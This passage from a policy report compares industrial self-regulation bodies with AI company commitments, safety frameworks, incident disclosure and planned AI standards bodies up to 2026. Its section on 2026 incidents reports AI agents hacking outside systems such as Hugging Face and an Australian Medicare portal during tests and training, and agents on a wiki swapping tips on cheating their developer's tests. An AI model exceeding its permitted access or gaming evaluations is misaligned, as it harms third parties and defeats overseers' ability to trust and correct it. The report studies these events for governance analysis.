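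Donaghey and Reinecke conclude that company-led programmes can solve urgent problems quickly, but that workers need a part in governance to protect themselves after the brands leave. They draw on documents, 69 interviews and visits to four factories, which are good evidence of how each body worked but cannot show which one prevented more deaths. Few factories had a union, so any lasting gain in workers' power reached only a small minority. A useful test would compare repairs under both programmes with repairs at the factories that neither covered, which local engineering teams inspected separately.

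Competition with the Accord pushed the weaker Alliance to improve, as theories of competing labels would predict, because outsiders could easily compare the two. American students protested that the Alliance had no worker representatives, and it responded by creating its labour committee. Nine months after the Alliance launched, following requests from that committee, it added a rule against reprisals. The rule was narrower than the Accord's, since it covered only workers facing "an imminent and serious danger".

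### Disasters, exits, access and penalties

INPO, FINRA and the Accord had several advantages over the typical voluntary label. A disaster or scandal had frightened the firms or their customers, and firms could not easily leave. Inspectors could see inside the firms, and a firm that committed a serious breach could lose money or its place in the market. But none of the three bodies had all of these advantages.

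| Body | Who governs | What leaving costs | Heaviest pressure on a firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Utilities | Insurance becomes very hard to get | Other chief executives, with the NRC behind them | No power to close a plant |
| NASD | Brokers, under the SEC | The right to trade with the public | Expulsion | Traders controlled enforcement |
| Accord | Brands and unions | Legal action against a brand; lost orders for a factory | Over 200 brands stop buying | Factory owners excluded; limited duration |
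| Alliance | Brands | Little after a minimum of two years and a year's notice | Member brands stop buying | Unions had no vote |

NASD failed even though it could expel firms from the industry and had the trading data that revealed the abuse, because the people who profited from the abuse decided which cases to pursue. Stigler's argument about concentrated interests applies here, since each market maker gained a good deal from wide spreads and most investors did not know they were paying for them. INPO's members also oversee themselves, but they lose money when one of them has an accident, whereas NASD's market makers gained when their colleagues broke the rules. Self-regulation is therefore much safer when a member's misconduct harms the others.

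The Accord's main sanction worked because many customers acted together. If a single brand stops ordering, the factory may sell to someone else. Donaghey and Reinecke also note that buyers in ordinary schemes do not always withdraw orders after a breach. Under the Accord, a factory that retaliated against workers became ineligible to supply any signatory, while the Alliance left that decision to each brand. Factories could still look for buyers outside both programmes.

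The timing of the Accord is the best evidence that the disaster mattered. Labour groups had drafted a similar safety agreement in 2012, after earlier fires, but could not persuade even four companies to sign it. A year later the collapse led many more companies to sign the Accord, although no new law required them to.

Such pressure can fade. In 2015, once international attention had declined, the Bangladeshi government rejected 73 per cent of applications to register new unions. The Accord was due to end in 2018, and in 2020 a new council that included factory owners took over its work in Bangladesh. INPO has lasted more than 45 years, probably in part because the Price-Anderson Act still requires every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at someone else's plant.

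## The conduct of AI companies and AI standard bodies since 2016

INPO sends inspectors into reactors, and the Accord published its engineers' reports on factories. No outside body had comparable access to AI developers by 2026, so most of what the public knows about their conduct comes from documents the companies chose to publish. The best-studied evidence concerns the companies' promises to governments from 2023 onwards.

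### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

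Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a specific passage. A company earned a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the passage promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on almost a quarter of them, mainly because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled those cases.

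The 16 companies averaged 53.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The table averages the company scores that Wang and colleagues list for each commitment.

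| Commitment | Forum members (6) | Other signatories (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 88% |
| Sharing information on risks | 83% | 35% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Protecting model weights | 44% | 0% or 10% |

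The last cell has two values because Wang and colleagues give Palantir no marks for protecting model weights in one place and full marks in another. Their average for this commitment across all companies therefore appears as both 17 and 23 per cent.

Selection, rather than any effect of the Forum, could easily explain why its members scored higher than non-members. Its members are among the largest developers, with the most staff to test models and write up the results, and all six had signed in the first round. Inflection, the only first-round signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7 per cent, about the same as several companies that signed later. Joining the Forum, or being the kind of company that joins, may therefore have mattered more than signing early, but this inference rests on a single company.

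Some of the high scores are weak evidence of good conduct. Many companies earned the full score for marking AI-made audio and images because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent. The indicator for joining a forum that shares safety practices measured membership rather than compliance, and all 16 companies got the point because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

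The pattern of scores partly resembles Berliner and Prakash's finding that members of the UN Global Compact did better on cheap, visible steps than on costly ones. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only Anthropic, and perhaps Palantir, published evidence of a programme to catch insiders who might steal a model. But companies have good reason to keep quiet about security, so a zero there is weaker evidence of neglect than a zero for, say, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which work only if people know about them.

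Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. The scores can also be too generous, because nobody inspected the companies to check their accounts, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average of 53 per cent is therefore the share of indicators for which companies published adequate evidence, and the share of promises kept could be higher or lower.

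The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023, and some were already red-teaming their models. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish reports on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they acted differently than they would have otherwise. Requiring such reports would make the commitments' effect somewhat easier to judge, though the evidence would still come only from the companies.

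### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. Each framework would state which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases.

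Four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller developer Magic) had published safety frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By May 2025 there were 12, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The deadline probably helped, since the number tripled in eight months, but it then stopped rising. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese ones, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. None of the eight was penalised.

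Having a framework is the easiest part of what the companies promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, accept that this may be natural in a field without those industries' decades of practice. Their more serious finding is that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company would decide or to determine whether it has kept its word, which means that a framework this vague does not meet the definition of a standard.

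Stelling and colleagues also note that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into their reporting requirements. Such laws could make companies take their frameworks more seriously, but they could also give companies a reason to keep the wording vague, since a company can be punished only for breaking a clear commitment.

Few outsiders can tell whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. Such reviews are an improvement on self-reporting, but the company chooses and pays the reviewer, as the plants did under the old audit system in Gujarat.

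In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its framework a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone falls behind and may leave a less careful rival in the lead. But the pledge would have mattered most in a close race, because a company with a comfortable lead gives up much less by pausing.

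Anthropic's decision illustrates Prakash and Potoski's point that outsiders have less reason to believe a firm's own policy than a programme's rules. Nobody outside Anthropic had a vote on the change, whereas a company wanting to weaken an FSC rule would need majorities in the social and environmental chambers. It is unclear whether the change also breached the Seoul commitments, which left each company to set its own thresholds, and no body has the authority to decide.

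### How long companies took to disclose the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) got into outside computer systems during tests and training. These incidents are better evidence of companies' conduct than published frameworks are, because the dates show when a company knew something that others did not. The table shows four of the many incidents that involved OpenAI.

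| Where OpenAI's agents went | When | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI later identified the attackers as its agents |
| DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers | 11 May–2 July | Outside researchers published a report on 4 September |
| RubyGems, an online store of free software components | May | Outside researchers published an account on 11 September |
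| The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's health insurance system | 19 June | Australia's prime minister announced it in late September |

OpenAI was not the first to tell the public about any of the four. In the Hugging Face case the delay was short. According to its own technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this the same month.

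The wiki case reflects much worse on the company. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that the researchers counted 3,103 agents making 14,666 changes to the site. The agents exchanged tips there on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI issued a narrower denial, saying that its lawyers had not pressured anyone.

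OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the researchers published their report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing this sort of behaviour. That was true, but OpenAI could have disclosed the incident without one.

The Medicare case has the fullest record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an agent researching medical spending hacked into the portal on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, which operates the portal. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

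Up to 54 days therefore passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia. A rule requiring notice within 15 days of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least two weeks, but would not have shortened the time before discovery. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, The Straits Times, 2026).

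The government caused some of the delay. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on the fifth day and rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on the ninth day. A senior official also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about it without mutual agreement, which suggests that governments, like regulated firms, may prefer to announce bad news later.

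Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Detecting breaches of this kind depends heavily on how hard the company looks. OpenAI began looking thoroughly only after the public scandal over the Hugging Face attack. Its substantial review went back to November 2025, cost more than $500,000 a day and led it to notify more than 100 organisations worldwide.

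Companies that search harder find more incidents, so it is hard to rank them by the number they disclose, and a developer that has disclosed nothing may have the worst record. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving the country's government websites. Its shorter list could mean that its agents behaved better, that it searched less, or that it had fewer agents running.

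The wiki and RubyGems cases show that outsiders can sometimes detect misconduct without a company's help. In the wiki case, four researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They could do this because the agents left traces on a public website. Outsiders could not have detected an agent that misbehaved entirely within OpenAI's own systems in this way.

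### What companies had to report

The United States had no law requiring OpenAI to disclose these incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to Nolan, the deadline is 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases.

A Commission spokesman told Euractiv, for its article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but had filed no formal report on RubyGems. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been nothing serious to report.

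Accounts of the wiki case conflict. EFE and Nolan report that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about it but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesman is quoted as mentioning only "an incident report" from OpenAI, so he may have meant the one about Hugging Face. Alternatively, OpenAI may have filed a report only after the story broke.

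The deeper problem is that the rules were not written with such an event in mind. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. A wiki full of agents does not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Where the text is unclear, the company is the first to judge whether an incident is serious, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

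On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Australian officials, citing news reports, understood that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. These deadlines would be short, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, and therefore when the deadline begins. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that expanding the existing transparency laws would be a more durable solution.

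### Industry influence on AI bodies

Capture is harder to observe than late disclosure in AI bodies. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, had over 100 members by 2020, more than half of them non-profits, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). The digital rights group Access Now had joined about a year earlier. It said in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help create and enforce accountability mechanisms, though it thought ethical principles could only be a first step.

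Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its letter, it said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it had not seen the Partnership influence member companies' attitudes. It also said that members' views differed so radically that the resulting publications were of little use to it. It wanted an outright ban on some technologies, including facial recognition, and recognised that the Partnership would not support one.

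This is better evidence that the Partnership had little effect than that it was captured. Non-profits outnumbered companies, and the Partnership had no binding rules to weaken. Access Now also wanted something that a consensus body with company members was unlikely to endorse. A group with milder demands might have found the Partnership more useful. But if Access Now was right that a year of talks had not changed what companies thought, that is evidence against Scherer and Palazzo's hope that open debate would change companies' views.

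Companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, representatives of its members make up its board, and no campaigners have votes, so it cannot be captured in the usual sense. Its technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice may be useful, since its members' engineers know more about testing frontier models than most outsiders do. However, the firms that made the Seoul commitments are also advising on what counts as keeping them, and a law or public body that adopted the Forum's guidance would import that conflict of interest.

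Outside reviewers have a similar problem with access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the reviewers had only a few days in the company's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that such groups had to weigh how much scrutiny they could apply without losing access.

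The reviewers still published findings that embarrassed the company, including METR's report in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The review therefore had value despite the limits on access, and there is no evidence that METR softened its conclusions. The restriction on scope matters more, because even an honest reviewer cannot report on events that the terms exclude.

The most detailed complaint about capture concerns JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which run the committee, to produce these standards. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that the tech industry dominated the process. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, cites the group's finding that 54 of the committee's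 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent.

Industry's majority depends on counting consultants as industry, since companies alone made up 38 per cent. The campaigners' choice is defensible because consultants often work for companies, but some may have other clients, such as public bodies. Seats are also an imperfect measure of power, because national standards institutes cast the formal votes. Before the vote, anyone from a member country can comment on the drafts during a public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But the drafters have much of the influence, and they are disproportionately from industry.

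Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Commission that the committee published neither minutes nor a list of participants and bound participants to confidentiality. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was one of the standards bodies' key principles and part of a code of conduct that every participant had to respect. Such a code may improve behavior in meetings, but outsiders cannot learn from it who proposed a clause or who had it removed.

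The campaigners then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own institutions. She had opened an inquiry by 30 September 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025). She told the Commission's president that the inquiry concerns whether the Commission ensures that the standards bodies work in a transparent, inclusive and accountable way. The inquiry does not examine the content of the standards, so a finding that the process is too secretive would not show that industry had weakened any rule.

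Two academics, Karen Yeung and Shaw, want the Commission to take over standards for digital products that provoke significant political disagreement. They argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests, citing JTC 21 as an example (University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). Giving the Commission this work would remove the advantage companies gain from being able to staff committees, but not their information advantage, since officials would still need engineers to tell them what was feasible.

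By Carpenter and Moss's test, capture at JTC 21 is unproven. Companies have the numbers and the motive, but the test also requires evidence that they moved a rule away from the public interest. That evidence would come from comparing the committee's drafts and reading its minutes, which the committee keeps confidential.

### Writing the Code of Practice and the European standards

The EU drafted its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI much faster than its harmonised standards. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups began work in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published drafts in November, December and March. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most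 capable models.

The standards had a 16-month head start and were still unfinished when JTC 21 presented a new delivery calendar at the end of 2025. ETUC reports that the calendar set strict time limits for the committee's comment resolution stage, and that its dates were subject to regular updates. The time limits suggest that working through objections was taking too long. They don't show that any group was blocking the standards, since a committee that has never written rules for a new technology may simply be slow.

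The voting arrangements probably explain some of the difference in speed. Participants in the Code, unlike FSC's half-chambers, had no veto, because the chairs drafted the text and could leave objections unresolved. Each standard, by contrast, has to pass through working drafts, public comment and a formal vote. The Code also had a narrower scope and a deadline set by the Act.

But the chairs' authority to ignore objections makes access to them more important. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained that the largest AI companies had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs while other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. The Commission could reply that the companies would have to carry out the rules and knew most about their models. That argument would justify nearly any privileged access for industry, so it matters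 whether the text changed in the companies' favour.

One change in the safety chapter gives the complaint some support. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models always had to assess, and the third moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. Assessment stayed compulsory for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The change is consistent with capture, since companies preferred a shorter list, but the chairs may also have decided on the merits that discrimination arises mostly from how people use a model, which other parts of the Act regulate.

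Companies can decline to sign the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. JD Irving similarly left FSC in the Maritimes, but a forest company that gave up its certificate was free of FSC's rules, while Meta still has to comply with the AI Act and must find another way to show that it does. The Code's drafters therefore had less reason than FSC to soften a rule to keep a signatory.

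### The position at the end of 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and by 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to EFE. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If it does not, the Commission will have only weak powers over testing, the stage at which the 2026 incidents took place, despite its strong powers over released products.

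The Australian government planned AI safety legislation for 2027, Information Age reports. OpenAI told the inquiry there that it would welcome mandatory incident reporting. OpenAI may be sincere, and it also gains if the same duty falls on rivals that have disclosed less. In the United States, the main developments were a voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September and plans for a standards authority.

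This record is short. Wang and colleagues scored companies at most 17 months after they had signed, most of the safety frameworks date from 2025, and the EU's enforcement powers are a few months old. A short record is better evidence of failure than of success. The 29 days OpenAI spent on the Medicare notification show that its procedures did not work in that case. Showing that new procedures work would take years of incidents, or a long period in which outsiders looked for incidents and found none.

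There are also too few companies, and will continue to be too few, for the methods that researchers used on forests. A matched comparison of the Code's signatories with similar non-signatories would have little more than Meta as a non-signatory, and any difference between Meta and the others could come from almost anything about Meta. However, the incidents of 2026 provide repeated observations of the same few firms, and the AI Office will receive dated reports of some of them.

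## How the bodies planned in 2026 compare with the older ones

Nobody had the right to check whether AI companies kept the promises they made to governments in 2023 and 2024. By December 2026, three American plans would provide for a checker. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing their own standards body. Six companies had signed a White House accord in which each agreed to hire an outside auditor. California had passed a law under which the state designates private assessors. The plans differ in who writes the rules, who chooses the checker and what a firm loses if it fails, so different parts of the older record apply to each.

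### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation, modelled on the stockbrokers' self-regulator FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would have to hire world-class engineers and pay for large amounts of computing. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for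 Frontier AI.

The companies had first wanted a federal supervisor. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, cites The Information's sources as saying that the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the plan stalled. According to the sources, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further.

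The Authority would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before their release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

It would therefore combine work that FSC and its accreditor, ASI, divide between them. The founders had not decided who could join or whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account of the Authority's enforcement powers.

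The people under discussion to lead it included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano are well qualified, but their inclusion shows how hard it will be to find experts without ties to the firms. METR would be an obvious applicant for accreditation from a body that its founder advised.

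One news aggregator has since reported that the Authority has launched. But neither the three companies nor any news organisation with its own sources appears to have confirmed this, so the Authority is best treated as a plan.

The Authority would copy FINRA's industry funding and many of its duties, but not its compulsory membership or its supervision by the SEC. A developer could leave the Authority and go on selling its models, and no public agency would supervise the Authority. FINRA's predecessor, NASD, had both safeguards and still let its traders decide whom to prosecute, though the safeguards eventually corrected it.

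The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose operating board consists of representatives of its member companies, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. 李 reports that the new body is meant to be more forceful and more directly involved in testing. Someone who had worked on the Forum doubted that the new body would help much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public concern by creating another organisation.

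### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It is 308 words long, according to Emirates 24|7's *Silicon Valley AI founders back Trump's self-policing AI safety plan*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of its wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

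1. "Robust" internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber-attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

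The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and the text says it may "make sense to codify these steps" into law over time.

An outsider could check whether a company has a team, an auditor and a committee, but could not judge from the accord whether the controls are robust, so most of the accord falls short of the definition of a standard. According to National Law Review, it also lacks qualifications for auditors, a test of their independence, prescribed methods and a duty to publish their findings. It names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalty.

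The White House's AI task force filled in a few of these gaps. It adopted its charter in October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), and met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would implement the internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord nonbinding.

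The dates make the accord easier to check, but companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor may therefore start work with no fixed standards to audit against, and might then help write the ones it later applies. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also leaves open whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the president named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the accord, thinks the FTC could still act against a company that broke its public promise. The 2016 facial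 recognition code also relied on the FTC to enforce public promises. This kind of enforcement would work best for the accord's dated milestones, because it is much easier to show that a company failed to hire an auditor than that its controls were not "robust".

Nobody has settled who should pay AI auditors, how much access they should get or to whom they should report. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that suddenly have to check some of the world's richest companies. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right,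 staff who fear for their jobs will tell an auditor less, and an AI auditor probably needs their help more than an engineer measuring a chimney does.

### California's law and Dean Ball's proposal

Under California's SB 813, the state designates the independent verification organisations that may act as assessors. AB 1405 deals with the independence of AI auditors. Unlike the accord, both measures put a public authority between the company and its assessor or auditor.

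The closest older parallel is the audit system in Gujarat before the experiment. Auditors there also needed official certification, but they depended on the plants that hired them and passed most of the readings that should have failed. State designation excludes unqualified auditors, but if developers can pick among the designated bodies, it does little to keep them from choosing the most lenient one. California will get more from its law if officials also assign the assessors, or pay a second team to repeat some of their tests.

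Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, set out a more ambitious design in a 2025 paper on the private governance of frontier AI. A government body would license private regulators, which would publish safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one, and the regulator would audit them every year. In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. It would lose this if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the regulator withdrew its certificate. The government could take away the licence of a regulator that ignored breaches.

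When SB 813 was introduced in 2025, it was closer to Ball's idea. It would have given a developer a legal defence in some injury cases if a designated body had certified its model. The 2026 law does not go as far as Ball's safe harbour, and no court has yet decided how much weight an assessment carries. Developers therefore have less to gain from taking part, and injured people keep more of their right to sue.

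A voluntary body can take away only what membership is worth, and the safe harbour would partly solve this problem by making membership worth more. In the earlier example, a firm shirked because complying cost 50, while a one-in-ten chance of losing 200 meant an expected loss of only 20. If the certificate also brought legal protection worth 400, a firm that was caught would lose 600, the expected loss would rise to 60, and the firm would comply. But part of that 400 is compensation that victims of misuse would no longer receive. The protection is also worth most to developers whose models are most likely to cause harm, so they would have the strongest reason to apply.

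Ball's scheme would also let developers choose among regulators. Lerner and Tirole's work suggests that firms with good reputations would choose friendlier regulators even if they had nothing to hide. When outsiders bear the harm, the market does not correct for a regulator that is too lenient, so the scheme has to rely on the threat of revoking the regulator's licence. That threat depends on a government agency noticing the leniency, and the agency would need some of the technical staff that the private regulators were supposed to make unnecessary.

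In November, Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies joined the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The Paris call has much the same design as the UN Global Compact, in which companies make public promises but nobody inspects them. Australia, by contrast, plans legislation for 2027 that would apply to developers whether or not they had signed anything.

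### Feature by feature

The last column of the table shows how well the older record predicts the new bodies' performance on each feature, and whether predictions based on it are likely to be too high or too low.

| Feature | Older bodies | Bodies planned in 2026 | Older record as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Over 1,000 members at FSC, about 3,200 firms at FINRA, 27 at INPO | Three founders of the Authority; six companies in the accord | Worse, except for INPO |
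| Votes outside industry | Two thirds at FSC; few or none at NASD's committees | None announced for the Authority, none in the accord | Worse for FSC, better for NASD |
| Who picks and pays auditors | Usually the audited firm | The audited firm under the accord; in California the state decides who may assess | Better |
| Sanctions | Loss of a certificate at FSC, expulsion at FINRA, none in the early Responsible Care | None announced for the Authority or the accord | Better for bodies without sanctions |
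| Credible threat of regulation | Varied by country and over time | Weak in Washington; stronger in the EU, California and Australia | About the same |
| Buyers who reward compliance | Retailers and brands that wanted a label | No public certificate for buyers to look for | Worse, probably too favourable |
| Visibility of violations | Satellites, neighbours and cameras can detect many | Mostly inside company systems | Worse, probably too favourable |
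| Speed of change | Years or decades | Weeks or months between models | Worse, understates the cost of delay |
| Dependence on members' expertise | Considerable, with many independent specialists | Very heavy | Worse, understates the risk of capture |

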